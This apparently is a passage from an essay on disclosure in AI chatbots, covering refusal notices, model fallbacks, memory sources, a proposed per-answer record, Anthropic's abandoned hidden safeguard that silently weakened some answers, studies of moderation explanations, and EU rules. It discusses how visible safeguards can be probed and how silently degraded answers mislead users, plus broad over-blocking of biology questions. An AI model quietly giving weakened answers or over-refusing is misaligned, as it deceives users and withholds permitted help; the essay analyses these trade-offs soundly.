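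The marker can also mislead if an app displays nothing else. After a fallback, Anthropic's software may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. The replies carry no marker because no model has declined a request, although each response still includes the name of the model that wrote it. An app that showed only the marker could therefore lead users to assume that the original model wrote these later replies.

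Even when a chatbot names a precise category for a refusal, users learn which subject was restricted but not why. In *Silenced by Design* (2026), El Touny describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the material, and El Touny concluded that Copilot's refusal felt like censorship. But the comparison doesn't show whether Microsoft was avoiding politics, graphic violence or something else.

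El Touny would have preferred Copilot to attribute the refusal to graphic violence and a continuing conflict. That explanation would be an improvement only if it were accurate. If something else had triggered the filter, the product would have replaced the user's own theory with a false one.

The wording of OpenAI's notices affects how much users learn about its safety checks. When OpenAI runs extra checks on some requests about biology or cybersecurity, it may display "This content can't be shown". In an older notice, it told people that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". This wording is more alarming, but it names the subject and reveals that OpenAI was judging more than the latest message. In another current message, OpenAI warns that the checks may take time and offers a faster model that may be less capable, so users learn about the trade-off before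 accepting it.

### Memories and chance

ChatGPT can show a list, headed Sources, of the personal information it used in an answer. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reported in January 2026 that past chats had begun to appear there for paying users. According to Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI extended memory sources to all consumer plans that May. The list can include past chats, saved notes, standing instructions, files and connected email, and users can often correct or delete them there.

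If the teacher's chatbot had offered such a list when it mentioned her job search, she could have traced the remark to a note and deleted it. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped an answer, so ChatGPT may have used an item that isn't listed. The answer might also have been the same without a listed item.

OpenAI also has a help article about a "Context window full" notice on ChatGPT's free plan. This notice corrects the idea that the chatbot has stopped paying attention, but it would help more if it also identified the earliest message the model could still receive.

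Disclosure of chance is the least developed form. A standing warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't show whether a particular answer would change on another run. The product could run the question several times, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and notify the user when the answers differ in meaning. This would correct the theory that the chatbot had changed its mind, but people might then take agreement among most of the answers as proof that they are correct.

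### A record for one answer

These disclosures could appear together in a short record attached to each answer. Suppose a check had in fact flagged the teacher's reworded foxglove question and a smaller model had written the six-hundred-word reply. An invented record for that reply might look like this.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | You chose the larger model. The smaller model answered. |
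| Checks | One check flagged the request. Category: biology. Source: an earlier message. |
| Memories | "Teaches at a nursery school"; "Is writing a leaflet for parents" |
| Instructions | Provider's instructions, version of 1 March. Your hundred-word rule was included. |
| Variation | The product generated one reply. It did not test whether another would differ. |

The model line would confirm that the product had switched models, but not why. To understand the reason, the teacher would need the line about checks, which points to a safeguard and makes it less likely that the switch was meant to save money. The model line takes up little space, reveals nothing private and is of little use to anyone with bad intentions. A product could show it prominently after a switch and otherwise keep it in a menu. The line wouldn't show whether the provider had held the model back, as Anthropic did with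 Fable 5 when it first came out.

Disclosing safety checks needs more care. Classifiers run on every request, so listing the checks that found nothing would be clutter. After a block, it is useful to name the category that was flagged, but this can embarrass the user on a shared screen, especially if the category is self-harm or crime. It also gives some information to people trying to get around the safeguard, and quoting the exact sentence that triggered the check would give them much more. A sensible compromise would be to name the broad category and the kind of source, without quoting the text or giving a score.

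The list of memories can expose the most about a user. It helps her find outdated or unwanted notes, but a colleague looking over her shoulder or anyone who borrowed her phone could read it too. It should stay closed until she opens it, and it should be left out when she shares the conversation. OpenAI already leaves Sources out of chats shared through a link. A long list would also make the one note that mattered hard to find, so the product could put the notes most relevant to the question first.

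The line about instructions would be especially useful to the teacher, because it would show that the model had received her hundred-word rule and failed to follow it. She would then know that a longer context window wouldn't have helped. The provider's own instructions are too long to print under every answer, but a dated link would let people see whether they had changed. If another company built the product, its instructions might contain business secrets, and the full text of any safety rule could help someone look for gaps. It would be less risky to disclose that such instructions exist and summarize the subjects they restrict.

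The line about variation raises no privacy problem, but people would soon stop reading it if it were the same every time. It would be useful only when the product had run the question more than once and got conflicting answers. Each extra run takes time and computing power, so a provider might reserve the extra runs for factual questions where a mistake could do harm, such as whether laurel is poisonous.

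Software should produce the record from its logs, because a record written by the model would be another self-explanation. Even an accurate record would list only what went into an answer, not why the model chose its words. If the record of a refusal showed no flagged check, that would suggest the refusal came from training or the instructions, but the user couldn't tell which. The user also has to trust the provider to fill in every line, so an outside auditor would need to compare a sample of records with the logs.

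### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic gave reasons for its invisible limit on Fable 5 even as it abandoned the policy. Its statement, quoted by Willison, amounts to an argument with four premises, the last of which is implied:

1. When a safeguard is visible, people can probe it by watching which of their attempts it stops.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, and making it robust takes time.
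3. An invisible safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, so it affects fewer legitimate ones by mistake.
4. Releasing the model sooner, with fewer mistakes, is worth leaving users unaware.

The premise about probing is plausible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers the same defence, that a block clearly signals failure, whereas a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise. One commenter replied that a rival government would soon learn to spot the weakened answers. Another doubted this, since a rival who had never seen Fable's full-strength work on such problems would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with. The doubt seems reasonable, but honest users would find a hidden limit hard to detect for the same reasons.

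Another question in the essay is why, if silence protects better, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous. Anthropic could answer that its visible checks in those areas were ready in time, but it got them ready by accepting a great many mistakes.

Fable 5's biology check supports the premise that precision takes time. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, it reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise check would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It avoided both delay and concealment by disclosing the check. Biology users had a frustrating two months, but they knew that a check was stopping them and could report its errors.

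Some evidence also supports the claim that invisible safeguards can be narrower. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it told Goldman that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Someone commenting on the essay had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. A narrower hidden safeguard might have avoided this interruption.

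However, nobody outside Anthropic could check how few mistakes the hidden safeguard made. People can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so the company would have lost one of its main ways of finding them, and the few complaints would have made the safeguard look precise. According to the essay, the safeguard could also have grown broader over time without outsiders being able to tell this from an ordinary decline in the model.

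The premise about downsides is the weakest, and Anthropic abandoned it when it called its choice the wrong trade-off. One downside is misleading research. Suppose an engineer asks Fable to write code for two methods of training a model, and the hidden safeguard weakens only one of the programs. The engineer may conclude that the method itself is worse, publish the result and mislead others. A visible refusal would have delayed the engineer by an afternoon. Friends of the essay's author who work on AI safety also reportedly couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the limit, and were very hesitant to use Fable.

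The policy also gave users reason to doubt answers it hadn't affected. This doubt was misplaced for nearly everyone, since the estimate Willison reproduced was that the policy affected 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, the limit could have affected as many as 30% of theirs (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests, it could have affected up to 3%. An organisation that didn't know whether it was one of them couldn't tell whether either of these figures or zero applied to its own requests.

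Providers have good reason to keep some details secret. They can tell users that a classifier acted without revealing its rules, its threshold or the words that triggered it. This notice gives some information to people probing the safeguard, but it also keeps honest users from mistaking a restricted answer for the model's best work.

### Whether disclosure works

The best large-scale evidence on the effects of explaining moderation decisions comes from Reddit and predates modern chatbots. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts and compared how users behaved after moderators removed their posts. Those who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated programs worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for chatbot providers.

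The study was observational, and moderators who explain removals may differ in other ways from those who don't. In a related paper, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had recently been removed. Thirty-seven per cent didn't understand why their post was removed. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

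On Reddit, an explanation teaches people a rule they can follow next time. An explanation would also help a chatbot user who had broken a rule. It would be less useful to the teacher, whose question was legitimate and who would learn only that the check makes mistakes.

More information can also reduce trust. Kizilcec (2016, *How Much Information?*) ran an experiment with 103 students who marked one another's essays in an online course. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or lenient markers. Some students saw only their final grade, some also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and some saw the grade, the explanation, the original marks and the calculation. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the explanation restored trust, but adding the marks and calculation reduced it again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information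 made no difference to trust.

A refusal also disappoints users, so Kizilcec's result supports showing a short explanation first and keeping the full record in a menu. But the experiment was small, and trust is not the same as understanding. The students who saw the original marks may have trusted the grade less because they saw how much their markers disagreed. A provider that judged disclosure only by its effect on trust would have a reason to hide accurate but unflattering details.

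Tests with chatbots have so far covered only parts of the problem. Nahar and colleagues found that the reasons they tested made refusals noticeably more satisfying only when refusals were rare. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that its labels didn't weaken the chatbot's influence. Neither study tested whether a notice corrected a mistaken theory about a refusal or a change of model.

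Forum posts suggest that a label can show users which model answered but leave them unsure why. The user who wrote *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* had seen the label "GPT-5 used" and still suspected either an undisclosed substitution or a labelling error. In the thread that Diana started, some participants dismissed OpenAI's stated reason for rerouting messages, that sensitive conversations needed extra care, as an excuse for cutting costs. One claimed to have screenshots of rerouted messages about nothing sensitive. If so, the messages could have been rerouted by mistake, but users couldn't tell from the label.

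These customers were angry, and people the label had reassured had little reason to post. A provider could learn more by randomly varying the notice and comparing people's explanations with the log, since a notice that reassures people may still leave them with the wrong explanation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something like a reason category on social media. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' material must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts material it considers illegal or against its terms. This covers removal, reduced visibility, suspended payments and suspended accounts. The company must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, identify the legal or contractual rule, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. The duty has applied to all hosting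 services since February 2024.

Article 17 probably doesn't cover ordinary chatbot refusals, because it protects information the user provided, and a refusal withholds text the model might have written. The article also applies only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service. That description better fits features such as a public page where people share conversations or publish their own versions of a chatbot. If a provider removed a shared conversation or custom chatbot, or closed the user's account, for breaking its rules, the case for a statement of reasons would be much stronger.

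Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. It also requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes, some texts on matters of public interest, and systems that try to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

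Article 50 would therefore entitle the teacher to know that she was talking to a machine, but not which model had answered, whether a classifier had flagged her question, or which memories the product had used. European data protection law may let her request some of the personal data behind an answer, as the ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study did, but only afterwards and not as a notice on the screen.
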